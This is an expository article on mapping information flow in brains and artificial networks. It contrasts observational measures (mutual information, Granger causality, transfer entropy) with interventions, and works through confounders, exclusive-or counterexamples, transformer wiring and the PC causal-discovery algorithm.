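# Observing versus intervening to map information flow inside neural networks

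## What it means to map information flow in a network

Brains and artificial neural networks both consist of parts that pass signals to one another. A map of information flow is a graph in which each node is a part of the network and an arrow from A to B means that A passes information to B. In artificial networks, researchers usually call the parts components. A component may be a single neuron or a whole layer, and its activation is the number or vector it outputs on a given input. In brains, the nodes are cells or regions whose activity an electrode or scanner can record.

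Researchers can look for the arrows by observing the network as it runs undisturbed and searching for parts whose activities are statistically dependent. A link based on this evidence is an observational edge. They can also intervene, changing one part and checking what else changes while the rest of the mechanism stays as it was. A link based on that evidence is a causal edge. The two kinds of edge can differ even in a network of three units.

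### One unit that drives two others

Suppose that unit C is randomly on half the time. Unit A copies C's state 90 percent of the time and unit B copies it 87.5 percent of the time, with independent errors, and there is no connection between A and B. Recordings of A and B will show them in the same state 80 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. If an experimenter forces A to stay on, B will still be on half the time, because B takes its state from C and forcing A doesn't change C. Forcing B likewise has no effect on A.

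C is a confounder, a common cause that makes two components covary even though neither affects the other. In *Advancing functional connectivity research from association to causation*, Reid, Headley and colleagues (2019) call confounding perhaps the biggest barrier to progress in mapping brain networks. They add that an unmeasured confounder is the worst case.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes observing a variable from forcing its value. It uses do(X = x) to mean forcing the variable X to take the value x. Here, P(B on | A on), the probability that B is on when A happens to be on, is 0.8. P(B on | do(A = on)), the probability that B is on after someone turns A on from outside, is 0.5. *Causality, mediation and time* describes the do operation as surgery because it removes the arrow pointing into X and leaves the rest of the system unchanged.

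The gap can also be one of size. Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, work through a model of three variables, in which each N is an independent random disturbance with mean 0 and variance 1:

Z₂ = N₂,  Z₁ = Z₂ + N₁,  Z₃ = Z₁ + 5Z₂ + N₃

The expected value of Z₃ is 3.5 when Z₁ is observed to equal 1, but only 1 when an experimenter sets Z₁ to 1. Observing Z₁ = 1 is evidence that Z₂ is also positive (0.5 on average), and Z₂ directly adds five times its value to Z₃. Setting Z₁ provides no evidence about Z₂, so the extra 2.5 disappears. Observing Z₂ = 1 and setting Z₂ = 1 both give an expected Z₃ of 6, because nothing else in the model affects Z₂.

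Raising Z₂ by one has a total effect of 6 on Z₃ along all paths. Of this, 5 is the direct effect of Z₂ on Z₃, and the remaining 1 passes through Z₁. Z₁ is therefore a mediator, a variable on the path between a cause and its effect. An experimenter can measure the direct effect alone by changing Z₂ while holding Z₁ constant.

Direct and indirect effects can oppose each other. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis directly but also prevents pregnancies, which themselves raise the risk of thrombosis. The pill's total effect could be near zero even though both effects are present. In nonlinear systems, including neural networks, a direct effect also depends on the values at which the experimenter holds the other variables. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and for whom the drug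 works only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect on recovery if aspirin is held at zero, this patient's untreated level, but it does have one if aspirin is held at a full dose.

### Dependence in bits

Ordinary correlation measures linear relationships only. Mutual information covers dependence of any form, and Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, explain it as a reduction in uncertainty: a truthful report of how a fair coin landed carries 1 bit. The mutual information between X and Y is the average number of bits that one gives about the other,

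I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent.

Units A and B are both on 40 percent of the time and both off 40 percent of the time, and each of the two mixed states occurs 10 percent of the time. Independent units would spend 25 percent of the time in each state. So I(A;B) = 0.8 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 × log₂(0.1/0.25), or about 0.28 bits. Timme and Lapish give the same table of probabilities for a pair of "magically linked" coins, where the second coin tends to land the way the first one did. Their second coin follows the first, whereas A and B both follow C, but any quantity computed from the table is the same in both cases.

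If recordings of C exist, an analyst can turn to conditional mutual information, the number of bits that one variable gives about another to someone who already knows a third:

I(X;Y|Z) = Σ p(x,y,z) log₂ [ p(x,y|z) / (p(x|z) p(y|z)) ]

While C is on, A is on with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.875. Both are on with probability 0.7875, which is the product of the two. The fraction inside the logarithm is therefore 1 and its logarithm is 0, and the same is true for every other combination of states. I(A;B|C) is therefore zero, so the 0.28 bits that A and B share came entirely from C.

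A zero of this kind does not prove that A has no effect on B. Suppose one arrow is reversed, so that A is the random coin, C copies A nine times in ten, and B copies C as before. C is now a mediator. The joint probabilities of the three units stay the same, so no number of snapshots can distinguish the two networks, yet B is now on 80 percent of the time when A is forced on. Weichwald and Peters call models observationally equivalent when they imply the same observational data, and such models can still predict different effects of interventions. Time-ordered recordings provide more information, which Granger causality and transfer entropy use by measuring how much the past of one series improves the prediction of another.

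Conditioning on a collider, a variable with two causes, can also create a dependence where none existed. Suppose A and B are independent and each is on half the time, and a unit D switches on when exactly one of them is on. A alone gives no information about B, but anyone who also knows D's state can work out B from A.

| Arrangement | I(A;B) | I(A;B) given the third unit | B on after forcing A on |
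|---|---|---|---|
| C drives A and B (C is a confounder) | 0.28 bits | 0 | 50% |
| A drives C, C drives B (C is a mediator) | 0.28 bits | 0 | 80% |
| A and B drive D (D is a collider) | 0 | 1 bit | 50% |

An analyst who conditions on every available variable will thus draw an edge between two unrelated units. Reid and colleagues describe the same problem in partial correlation, which is the correlation left between two series after subtracting what all the other series explain. They suggest dropping any link that appears under partial correlation but not under ordinary correlation, and they concede that this fails when two units share both a driver and a target. According to *Causal discovery methods in psychological research*, this effect of colliders also allows some algorithms to infer the direction of an arrow from observational data.

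### What neuroscientists mean by connectivity

*Discovering Brain Mechanisms Using Network Analysis and Causal Modeling* (Colombo and Weinberger, 2017) distinguishes three senses in which neuroscientists use the word connectivity. Structural connectivity is the pattern of physical connections between cells or regions. Functional connectivity is statistical association, such as correlation, between recorded activities, whether or not a physical connection exists. Effective connectivity is the causal influence of one neural element on another, which a causal edge represents.

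Usage is less settled than the definitions suggest. Reid and colleagues want functional connectivity to mean the causal interaction itself, and consider correlation one rather weak way to estimate it. At least one of the thirteen authors would rather abandon the term. Reid and colleagues also list Granger causality as a method for effective connectivity, although it uses only recordings.

Maps of the same brain in these three senses can look quite different. If one region drives a second, which drives a third, there are only two effective connections, but all three regions will covary. *On nodes and modes in resting state fMRI* calls this the "filling in" of a sparse effective map. Foster, He and colleagues (2016), in *Spontaneous Neural Dynamics and Multi-scale Network Organization*, report that some regions correlate strongly at rest though only indirect routes join them. Biologists have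 long had the full anatomical wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, with its 302 neurons and more than 7,000 connections, but Colombo and Weinberger quote the neuroscientist Matteo Carandini's complaint that it still hardly allows anyone to predict what the worm will do.

### The wiring of a transformer

Artificial networks have this problem too, even though their builders can read off every connection and its strength. The transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, shows why. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately.

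These components do not send their outputs to particular successors. Each one adds its output to the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer ℓ as a sum,

h_ℓ = h₀ + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k = 1 to ℓ

where h₀ is the vector for the input, and Attn_k and MLP_k are the contributions of the heads and the MLP in layer k. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) Whatever a head adds in the first layer is still one of the terms when the last layer reads the stream. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, any component can therefore influence any component downstream of it, including those in layers that are not adjacent.

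The number of possible connections grows quickly. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs across 12 layers (*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, 2023). A head receives input from every component in earlier layers, and an MLP receives these inputs plus the output of the heads in its own layer (*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, 2026). There are therefore 9,504 pairs of heads in which one can feed the other. Each pair has three possible connections because a head has three inputs: queries and keys, which set where it attends, and values, which set what it carries over from there. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) accordingly counts 28,512 possible edges between heads and 32,491 in the whole model. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) treats each component as separate at every token position,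 and counts roughly 590,000 edges for GPT-2 small on the prompts of one task and about 25.7 million for the larger Llama-3-8B.

The wiring diagram is complete but nearly useless as a map of information flow, because almost every possible connection exists. Researchers want to know which connections carry the information that matters for a given behaviour. They call the subset of components and connections that carries out a particular task a circuit. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) indicates how far the graph might shrink. Of the 28,512 possible channels between GPT-2's heads, 1,051 (under 4 percent) passed its statistical test at a false-discovery rate of 5 percent. These channels tend to be longer, with a median gap of five layers between the two heads, compared with four among all eligible pairs. But this graph covers the whole model, and any one task may need only a fraction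 of it.

### What observation and intervention offer

Observation yields many edges for little work. One set of recordings from the 156 heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small can be used to study all 12,090 pairs of them, so a question about another pair needs no new run. The recordings also capture what the network ordinarily does. For human brains, researchers often have little other data. Foster and colleagues describe how scans of people at rest yield maps of networks across the whole brain without surgery, and Weichwald and Peters name the scarcity of interventional data as one of the two main obstacles to causal claims in cognitive neuroscience. Some purposes do not require a causal edge. Weichwald and Peters mention the early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, for which a reliable statistical association is enough.

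Intervention tests the causal claim directly. In brains, researchers stimulate a region or study the effects of damage to it. In artificial networks, they can ablate a component (remove its contribution) or use activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with its value from another. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, illustrate the difference between observing and intervening with a language model that refuses certain requests. If the activations h at some layer predict refusal accurately, refusal is decodable from that layer, but an earlier layer may be causing both h and the refusal. If researchers instead replace h with a chosen value h̃, written do(h := h̃), and leave the rest of the computation intact, any change in the refusal rate must have come through h. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*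 (2026) makes the same distinction between information that an observer can extract from activations and information on which the model's behaviour depends.

Intervening requires a separate experiment for each question. Changing the 156 components of GPT-2 small one at a time takes 156 extra runs per prompt and gives total effects. Testing the direct effect along every connection separately takes 32,491. The results also hold only for the conditions of the test. Joshi and colleagues would let researchers conclude from a successful intervention that changing h changes refusal on prompts like those they tried, but not that they have found the mechanism of refusal or that the effect will carry over to a new kind of jailbreak.

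## Granger causality and transfer entropy on coin-flip processes

Each intervention requires a separate run, so researchers have looked for ways to infer the direction of influence from recordings alone. Timing is the obvious clue, because a cause comes before its effect. In *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009) trace the idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who proposed in 1956 that one series influences another if its past helps to predict the other's future. The economist Clive Granger turned this into a statistical procedure in 1969.

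### Prediction from two regressions

To find out whether X Granger-causes Y, an analyst fits two linear regressions. The first predicts the current value of Y from Y's own past. The second also uses the past of X:

Y(t) = a + b₁Y(t−1) + b₂Y(t−2) + … + e(t)

Y(t) = a′ + b′₁Y(t−1) + b′₂Y(t−2) + … + c₁X(t−1) + c₂X(t−2) + … + e′(t)

The terms e and e′ are the errors left over after each fit. Granger causality is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their variances:

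F(X→Y) = ln [ var(e) / var(e′) ]

Extra predictors can't make the best fit worse, so F is never negative, and it is zero when the past of X doesn't improve the fit. If a third series was recorded, the analyst can include its past in both regressions.

Suppose X takes a fresh random value at every step, with variance 1, and Y(t) = X(t−1) + N(t), where N is independent noise that also has variance 1. Y's past doesn't help predict Y, so a regression on Y's past alone leaves the full variance of 2. Adding X's past to the regression leaves only the noise, with variance 1, so F(X→Y) is ln 2, or about 0.69. In the other direction, neither series helps predict X, so F(Y→X) is 0, and the analyst has found the link and its direction without intervening.

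Barnett and colleagues regard Granger causality as a useful statistical description, but they write that only perturbing a system can unambiguously identify its physical causal structure.

### The same idea in bits

Linear regression can miss nonlinear relationships. The physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced a more general measure, transfer entropy, in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000). It is a conditional mutual information:

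T(X→Y) = I( Y now ; X past | Y past )

Transfer entropy from X to Y is the number of bits that X's past adds about Y's current value when Y's past is already known. It is zero when X's past doesn't change the probabilities of Y's current value, given Y's past. Researchers have applied it to neurons, cells, financial markets and language models.

Confounders can still create false edges, for example when C drives A after one step and B after two, so that A's past helps to predict B. Indirect paths cause similar trouble: if X drives Z and Z drives Y, the transfer entropy from X to Y is positive even though X has no direct connection to Y. Sun and Bollt proposed causation entropy to deal with this. It also conditions on the past of a third series (or several):

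C(X→Y) = I( Y now ; X past | Y past, Z past )

In the chain from X through Z to Y, the transfer entropy from X to Y conditioned on Z is zero. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) reports that transfer entropy without such conditioning produces many false links in tree-shaped networks.

Granger causality and transfer entropy coincide when all the series are jointly Gaussian, meaning that any set of their values follows a (multidimensional) bell curve. The entropy of a Gaussian variable with variance v is ½ ln(2πev). Transfer entropy is the difference between two such entropies, namely the uncertainty about Y given its own past and the uncertainty given both pasts. The constants cancel, which leaves

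T(X→Y) = ½ ln [ var(e) / var(e′) ], so F = 2T

The factor of two holds when both use natural logarithms. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) gives transfer entropy in bits, as half the base-2 logarithm of the same ratio. In the example above, where the ratio is 2, the transfer entropy is half a bit.

For Gaussian data, the choice between Granger causality and transfer entropy is a matter of convenience. Barnett and colleagues point out that the sampling distribution of F is available for large samples, which makes significance tests easy, whereas estimates of transfer entropy from binned data often fail to converge to the right value. For non-Gaussian data, a nonzero Granger causality still implies a nonzero transfer entropy, but transfer entropy can be nonzero even when Granger causality is zero.

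### Two systems built on exclusive-or

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016), in *Information Flows?*, argue that transfer entropy does not measure information flow. They define a flow from X to Y as information now in Y that was caused solely by X's past. Their two counterexamples use exclusive-or, written ⊕, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

In their first system, X is a fresh fair coin flip at every step, Y starts as a fair coin flip, and from then on

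Y(t) = X(t−1) ⊕ Y(t−1)

Y changes state when X is 1 and stays the same when X is 0. Because each value of X is a fair coin flip, Y's next state cannot be predicted from Y's history alone. The history of X supplies the one missing bit, so T(X→Y) is 1 bit.

But the history of X alone is just as useless for predicting Y(t). A list of button presses does not reveal whether the lamp is on unless the reader also knows whether the lamp was on at the start. Y(t) contains only one bit, and an analyst who started with X's history and then added Y's would attribute all of it to Y instead of X. James and colleagues conclude that the bit comes from the two histories together, so calling it a transfer from X overestimates the flow.

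The second system has three series. X and Y are both independent fair coin flips at every step, and

Z(t) = X(t−1) ⊕ Y(t−1)

Now T(X→Z) and T(Y→Z) are both 0, because neither Z's own past nor either input alone helps predict Z. An analyst who drew edges from transfer entropy would leave Z unconnected, though X and Y together determine it exactly. Causation entropy finds both inputs, because it lets the analyst condition on one while testing the other. It gives 1 bit from X and 1 bit from Y, which add up to 2 bits even though Z can carry at most 1 bit per step.

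Linear Granger causality is zero in both systems. In the first, Y(t) is uncorrelated with each past value of X and Y, so the best linear prediction is always the average, 0.5. The error variance is 0.25 with or without X's past, so F = ln(0.25/0.25) = 0. The same happens in the second system, even with both inputs in the regression. The linear model fails because X ⊕ Y = X + Y − 2XY, which contains a product term. Adding the product of the two inputs as a predictor would give a perfect fit.

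| Information about the output, in bits | First system (output Y) | Second system (output Z) |
|---|---|---|
| From the past of X alone | 0 | 0 |
| From the past of Y alone | 0 | 0 |
| From both together | 1 | 1 |
| Transfer entropy from X | 1 | 0 |
| Causation entropy from X | (no third series) | 1 |
| Linear Granger causality from X (as F) | 0 | 0 |

In the first system, X is one of the causes of Y, so an analyst who uses transfer entropy only to decide whether to draw an arrow will decide correctly. It would be wrong, though, to read the 1 bit as the amount that X contributed by itself. In the second system, transfer entropy misses the arrows, so it is unreliable even for deciding whether to draw them.

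James and colleagues chose exclusive-or for its simplicity, but it also occurs in nature. *Higher order definition of causality by optimally conditioned transfer entropy* (Kořenek, Sanda and Hlinka, 2024) discusses evidence that a single human cortical neuron can compute it, because two inputs that arrive together on its dendrite produce a weaker electrical spike than one input alone.

### What conditioning removes and what it adds

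Both failures occur because conditioning on a variable can add shared information as well as remove it. I(X;Y|Z) is therefore not simply what X and Y share after removing Z's contribution. In the earlier three-unit example, A and B shared no information until the analyst also knew the collider, D.

A decomposition of the information makes the point precisely. Williams and Beer (2011), in *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer*, distinguish three kinds of information that two sources can carry about a target. Unique information comes from one source and is absent from the other. Redundant information is available from either one, as when both sources are copies of the target. Synergistic information is available only from the two together, and exclusive-or is the standard example. If U₁ and U₂ are the unique parts, R the redundant part and S the synergistic part, then

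I(X₁,X₂ ; Y) = U₁ + U₂ + R + S

I(X₁ ; Y) = U₁ + R

I(X₁ ; Y | X₂) = U₁ + S

The third line follows from the first two. Conditioning on X₂ subtracts what X₂ provides by itself, U₂ + R, from everything the pair provides. This removes the redundant part, which X₂ already supplies, but keeps the synergistic part, which X₂ cannot supply alone. Compared with the second line, conditioning therefore removes R and adds S.

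Transfer entropy conditions on the target's own past, so it is the source's unique information plus the synergy between source and target. Its predecessor, delayed mutual information, is the information that X's last value gives about Y's current one with no conditioning at all. That is the unique part plus the redundant part. James, Masante Ayala and colleagues (2018), in *Modes of Information Flow*, separate the three kinds with one small system each:

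| How the system works | Delayed mutual information | Transfer entropy | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is a coin flip and Y copies it one step later | 1 bit | 1 bit | Unique |
| X and Y switch on and off together, in strict alternation | 1 bit | 0 | Redundant |
| Y is the exclusive-or of the last X and the last Y | 0 | 1 bit | Synergistic |

The difference also matters in real recordings. Williams and Beer analysed the heart rate and chest volume of a patient with sleep apnoea, using data that earlier researchers had used to compare delayed mutual information with transfer entropy. They found no detectable unique information in either direction. All of the delayed mutual information was redundant and all of the transfer entropy was synergistic, so the earlier researchers had compared two unrelated quantities. Heart rate helped to predict breathing mainly when chest volume was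 near its maximum or minimum.

Barrett (2014) found in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* that Gaussian systems also have synergy, often more of it than redundancy. Suppose a unit adds two independent signals and some noise, all with variance 1. Each signal alone gives 0.29 bits about the sum, but the two together give 0.79, which is 0.21 more than the separate amounts combined. Knowing one signal helps because it can be subtracted from the sum, leaving less variation to hide the other.

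Reporting only the unique part would solve this, but it requires a separate definition of one of the parts, because the three equations contain four unknowns (a fourth equation, for X₂, does not help determine them). There is no agreed definition. *Modes of Information Flow* borrows one from cryptography, in which the unique part is the length of the longest secret key two people could agree on if one saw X's past and the other saw Y's present, while an eavesdropper saw Y's past. In practice, James and colleagues compute an upper bound on this quantity. The bound gives 1 bit of unique flow when Y copies X and none in the exclusive-or system, as intuition suggests.

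### Intervening on the same systems

If an experimenter intervenes on the second system, setting X to 1 makes Z the opposite of Y, and setting X to 0 makes Z the same as Y. Y is a fair coin either way, so Z is on half the time in both cases, as it is without intervention. The average causal effect, P(Z on | do(X = 1)) − P(Z on | do(X = 0)), is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

Yet X does affect Z. If the experimenter could replay a run with the same coin flips and change only X, Z would flip every time. Turning X on turns Z on when Y is off, and turns Z off when Y is on. Each case occurs in half of the runs, so the two effects cancel in the average.

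For this reason, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, reject the average causal effect as a measure of an arrow's strength. X has a direct effect on Z when Y is fixed at either value, but no total effect on how often Z is on. Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, notes that average effects and effects on individual outcomes belong to different levels of Pearl's "ladder of causation". Effects on individual outcomes are on the higher level because they concern what would have happened in the same case had the cause been different.

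In the first system, fixing X beforehand leaves Y on in half of all runs at any given step. But if the experimenter holds X at 0 for a whole run, Y never changes, and if X stays at 1, Y alternates at every step. Y normally produces a random sequence, so the effect is obvious from watching a single run, but an experimenter who recorded Y only once per run would miss it. Flipping X once in a replayed run reverses every later value of Y, whereas in the second system it reverses only the next value of Z.

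Williams and Beer interpret the cancellation in terms of control. Someone who wants the lamp on but must decide whether to press the button without looking at the lamp can do no better than chance, while someone who looks first can succeed every time. Engineers call the first case open-loop control and the second closed-loop control. The unique part of transfer entropy corresponds to the influence X has regardless of the target's state, and the synergistic part to the influence that depends on that state.

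Jansma calculates that the average effect of one input to an exclusive-or has size |1 − 2p|, where p is the probability that the other input is on. The effect therefore cancels exactly only at p = 0.5. If Y is on 80 percent of the time, turning X on lowers the probability of Z from 0.8 to 0.2. The transfer entropy from X to Z rises from 0 to 0.28 bits, and linear Granger causality rises to ln(0.25/0.16), or 0.45. The transfer entropy from Y to Z stays at zero because X is still fair. Kořenek and colleagues use the same numbers to show that the inferred graph can change while the mechanism stays the same.

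Real networks rarely contain perfectly fair coins, so exact zeros should be rare too. Partial cancellation is a more realistic concern, and it affects maps made by observing as well as those made by intervening. In an artificial network, a researcher can check for it by running each input twice and changing one activation in the second run. If the changes in output are large but differ in sign across inputs, their average will be small even though their average magnitude is large. Nobody can restore a brain to its exact earlier state, so brain experiments usually have to rely on averages over trials.

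### Information flow defined by intervention

If observation is the problem, one could keep the bits and replace the recordings with experiments. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, start from the way hydrologists track a river: they add a dye that does not occur in the water naturally and look for it downstream. The equivalent for a network is to set A to random values unrelated to anything else and measure how much B reveals about them. Their information flow from A to B, while the experimenter also sets a group of other variables S, is

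I(A→B | do(S)) = Σ p(s) p(a|do(s)) p(b|do(a,s)) log₂ [ p(b|do(a,s)) / Σ p(a′|do(s)) p(b|do(a′,s)) ]

The outer sum runs over all values of s, a and b, and the inner sum over the possible values a′ of A. The fraction compares the probability of b after setting A to the value a with its average probability over all the values A might take. The formula has the same form as conditional mutual information, but with forced values in place of observed ones. If the result is positive, there must be a directed path from A to B that avoids S.

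Ay and Polani show the gain from intervening with two units that alternate between 0 and 1, always in opposite states. In one version, each unit copies the other's last state. In a second version, each unit inverts its own last state and ignores the other. The recordings are identical, and transfer entropy is 0 in both because each unit's past predicts its future perfectly. The interventional flow is 1 bit in the first version and 0 in the second.

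James, Barnett and Crutchfield nevertheless suspect that this measure shares the others' flaw of assigning to a pair of variables an effect that involves three. They give no calculation, but the coin-flip systems support their conjecture. In the second system, the flow from X to Z is 0 if the experimenter leaves Y alone and 1 bit if the experimenter also sets Y. The flow from Y to Z is likewise 0 or 1 bit, depending on whether the experimenter also sets X. Transfer entropy and causation entropy gave the same values. Intervention removes false edges that come from common causes and distinguishes copying from coincidence, but it does not determine how to divide a joint effect between two causes.

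Janzing and colleagues raise a different objection. Suppose Z is a fair coin, X copies Z, and Y is the exclusive-or of X and Z, so Y is always 0. Setting Z also fixes X. X then cannot vary to carry information, so the flow from X to Y with Z set is zero. But the connection from X matters, because without it Y would not always be 0. They propose instead cutting the connection, feeding the cut end random values drawn from X's usual distribution, and measuring how far the behaviour of the whole system departs from normal, as a relative entropy. In this example the result is 1 bit.

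Under their measure, the strength of an arrow from X to Y is never less than I(X;Y | all other direct causes of Y), and the two are equal when X is independent of the other causes. If there are no hidden common causes and the analyst conditions on the right variables, a positive conditional mutual information means the arrow exists. A zero is less informative, because when one cause is nearly a copy of another, conditioning on the second hides the influence of the first, however strong it is.

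Several researchers prefer to change the graph rather than the measure. Kořenek and colleagues draw a single "hyperlink" from the pair {X, Y} to the exclusive-or output and no link from either input alone. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, arrive at the same structure by intervention. They set all the sources to independent random values, then measure how much information each source gives about the target and how much the whole set gives. If the set's information exceeds the sum of the individual amounts, they count the difference as synergy. For exclusive-or, the synergy is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit.

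They also prove that redundancy disappears when the sources are independent. Jansma, who splits up average effects instead of bits, finds mostly redundant causal power in an OR gate with independent inputs that are rarely on, because switching on either input will probably switch on the output. They use "redundancy" for sources that carry the same information, while Jansma uses it for sources that can each do the same job.

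### The case for transfer entropy as a measure of prediction

Eight years before the critique by James, Barnett and Crutchfield, Lizier and Prokopenko (2008) argued in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* that transfer entropy measures how much knowing the source helps to predict the target, not how much changing the source would alter the target. They call the first predictive transfer and the second causal effect, for which they recommend Ay and Polani's measure. They attribute much of the confusion to using the word "transfer" for both.

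Transfer entropy and interventional information flow give different results on a cellular automaton called rule 54, a row of cells that are each on or off. Each cell's next state depends on its own current state and those of its two neighbours. Most of the row settles into a repeating background pattern, and small disturbances called gliders travel across it. In the background, transfer entropy is close to zero because each cell's history is enough to predict its next state. The interventional flow there is strong because changing a neighbour would change the cell. At a glider, transfer entropy rises sharply because the cell's history doesn't predict the glider's arrival. The interventional flow stays about the same as in the background because the same rule applies everywhere.

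Both results are correct. Transfer entropy is the better choice for finding the moving signals in this system, but it is a poor guide to the wiring. Averaged over the row, the flow from a cell to its right-hand neighbour is 0.523 bits, while transfer entropy with a history of 16 steps is only 0.080 bits, or 0.193 bits when also conditioned on the neighbour on the other side.

Shortening the history to a single step, while still conditioning on the other neighbour, raises the figure to 0.521 bits, almost exactly the interventional value. The analyst then conditions only on the target's other direct causes. Lizier and Prokopenko therefore suggest this version as the next best option for researchers who cannot intervene, provided that the recordings include the relevant combinations of states. In their example, a short circuit starts a fire only near flammable material. If the data never include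 a short circuit near flammable material, transfer entropy will not link the short circuit to the fire.

The two papers are closer on what transfer entropy means than their titles suggest. James, Barnett and Crutchfield accept it as a measure of reduced uncertainty and object only to interpreting it as a flow. Lizier and Prokopenko still call it information transfer, but they want researchers to establish the causal connections first, by intervention if possible, and to compute transfer entropy only along those connections.

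Where intervention is impossible, their advice is circular, because conditioning on the right causes requires knowing which ones are right. They propose building the list one source at a time, starting with the one that has the most significant transfer entropy. On the second coin-flip system, this procedure would select neither source, since neither X nor Y has any transfer entropy to Z until the other is on the list. Kořenek and colleagues warn that many commonly used algorithms search in the same way.

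## Conditional-independence graphs on a network whose units copy one another

Transfer entropy tests one directed link at a time, and the result depends on which other series the analyst conditions on. Causal discovery algorithms instead condition on many different sets of variables, find which pairs become independent, and return the causal graphs that fit the pattern. This can recover much of a network from recordings alone if every unit has some noise of its own, but it can fail if some units copy others exactly, no matter how many recordings there are.

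### What a causal graph predicts

An arrow from X to Y in a causal graph stands for a direct effect. It means that in an experiment that holds every other variable in the graph fixed, X and Y will covary if someone forces X to vary, but not if someone forces Y to vary (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019, *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*). Most of the theory assumes that no path of arrows leads back to its starting point.

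The graph also predicts which variables will be independent in undisturbed recordings. Suppose X and Y are independent, both drive Z, and Z drives W. X and W covary, but they are independent given the mediator Z. X and Y become dependent given Z, a collider between them, or given W, because W carries information about Z.

The general rule is d-separation. Two units are d-separated given a conditioning set S if every path between them is blocked, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. A path is blocked if S contains a confounder or mediator on that path. It is also blocked if it has a collider and S contains neither that collider nor anything the collider affects.

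Inferring a graph from data requires three assumptions. Under the causal Markov assumption, units that are d-separated in the graph are independent. Under faithfulness, the converse holds, so every independence in the data comes from d-separation in the graph. The third assumption is that the analyst has recorded every common cause of the recorded units.

*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists exclusive-or dependence, cancelling paths and deterministic relations as ways faithfulness can fail. Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026) give a model of cancelling paths in *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*. Suppose each unit increase in a hidden variable U directly raises V₁ by 0.5 and V₂ by 2, while each unit increase in V₁ lowers V₂ by 1. If U and V₁ both have variance 1, the covariance of V₁ and V₂ is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0. V₁ and V₂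 look unrelated, yet forcing V₁ up by one lowers V₂ by one.

The usual defence of faithfulness is that such a cancellation requires one exact combination of strengths, which has probability zero. Soares and colleagues reply that no finite sample can distinguish an exact cancellation from an approximate one. The defence is even weaker for deterministic relations, because they can be built into a system.

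Even when all three assumptions hold, several graphs may have the same d-separations and so fit the data equally well. Such graphs are Markov equivalent, like the confounder and mediator networks in the earlier three-unit example.

### The PC algorithm step by step

The best-known causal discovery algorithm is PC, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It relies on the assumptions implying that two units have a direct link if and only if conditioning on any set of other units leaves them dependent. In the network of X, Y, Z and W, it works as follows.

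1. Link every pair, which gives six links.
2. Delete the link between any two units that are independent without conditioning. This removes X–Y.
3. For each remaining link, condition on one unit that is linked to either end, and delete the link if the two ends become independent. Conditioning on Z removes X–W and Y–W.
4. Repeat with pairs of neighbouring units, then trios, until no link has enough neighbours left to test. Nothing more disappears here, so X–Z, Y–Z and Z–W remain.
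5. Find each pair of unlinked units with a shared neighbour. If they became independent without conditioning on that neighbour, it is a collider, so point both links towards it. X and Y were independent without Z, so the arrows run X → Z and Y → Z.
6. Orient other links where one direction would create a collider that step 5 did not find. An arrow from W to Z would make Z a collider between X and W, so the arrow must run Z → W.

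In this example, PC recovers the whole graph. In a chain from A through C to B, it would find the two links but not their directions.

Glymour and colleagues contrast PC with a simpler conditional-independence graph that conditions each pair on all the remaining variables. That graph would link X and Y because of the collider, whereas PC leaves them unlinked once any test finds them independent. PC can handle tens of thousands of variables on sparse networks. Its guarantee applies only in the limit of unlimited data, and faithfulness alone gives no bound on the error rate for a finite sample.

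Researchers studying an artificial network usually know the order of its layers, and a unit in a later layer cannot affect one in an earlier layer. If A is in layer one, C in layer two and B in layer three, a chain through C must therefore run from A to C to B. But a confounder can still make two units in successive layers covary, so layer order does not show whether a link between them exists.

### Two exact copies

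Suppose U is a fair coin in the input of a network. Units A and B in the first layer both copy U, and unit C in the second layer copies A. All four are always in the same state.

C shares 1 bit with A and 1 bit with B. Given B, the states of A and C are both certain, so I(A;C|B) = 0, and I(B;C|A) = 0 for the same reason. Conditioning therefore removes the real link from A to C as well as the false link from B to C. The data are symmetrical between A and B, so an analyst cannot tell from them which unit drives C.

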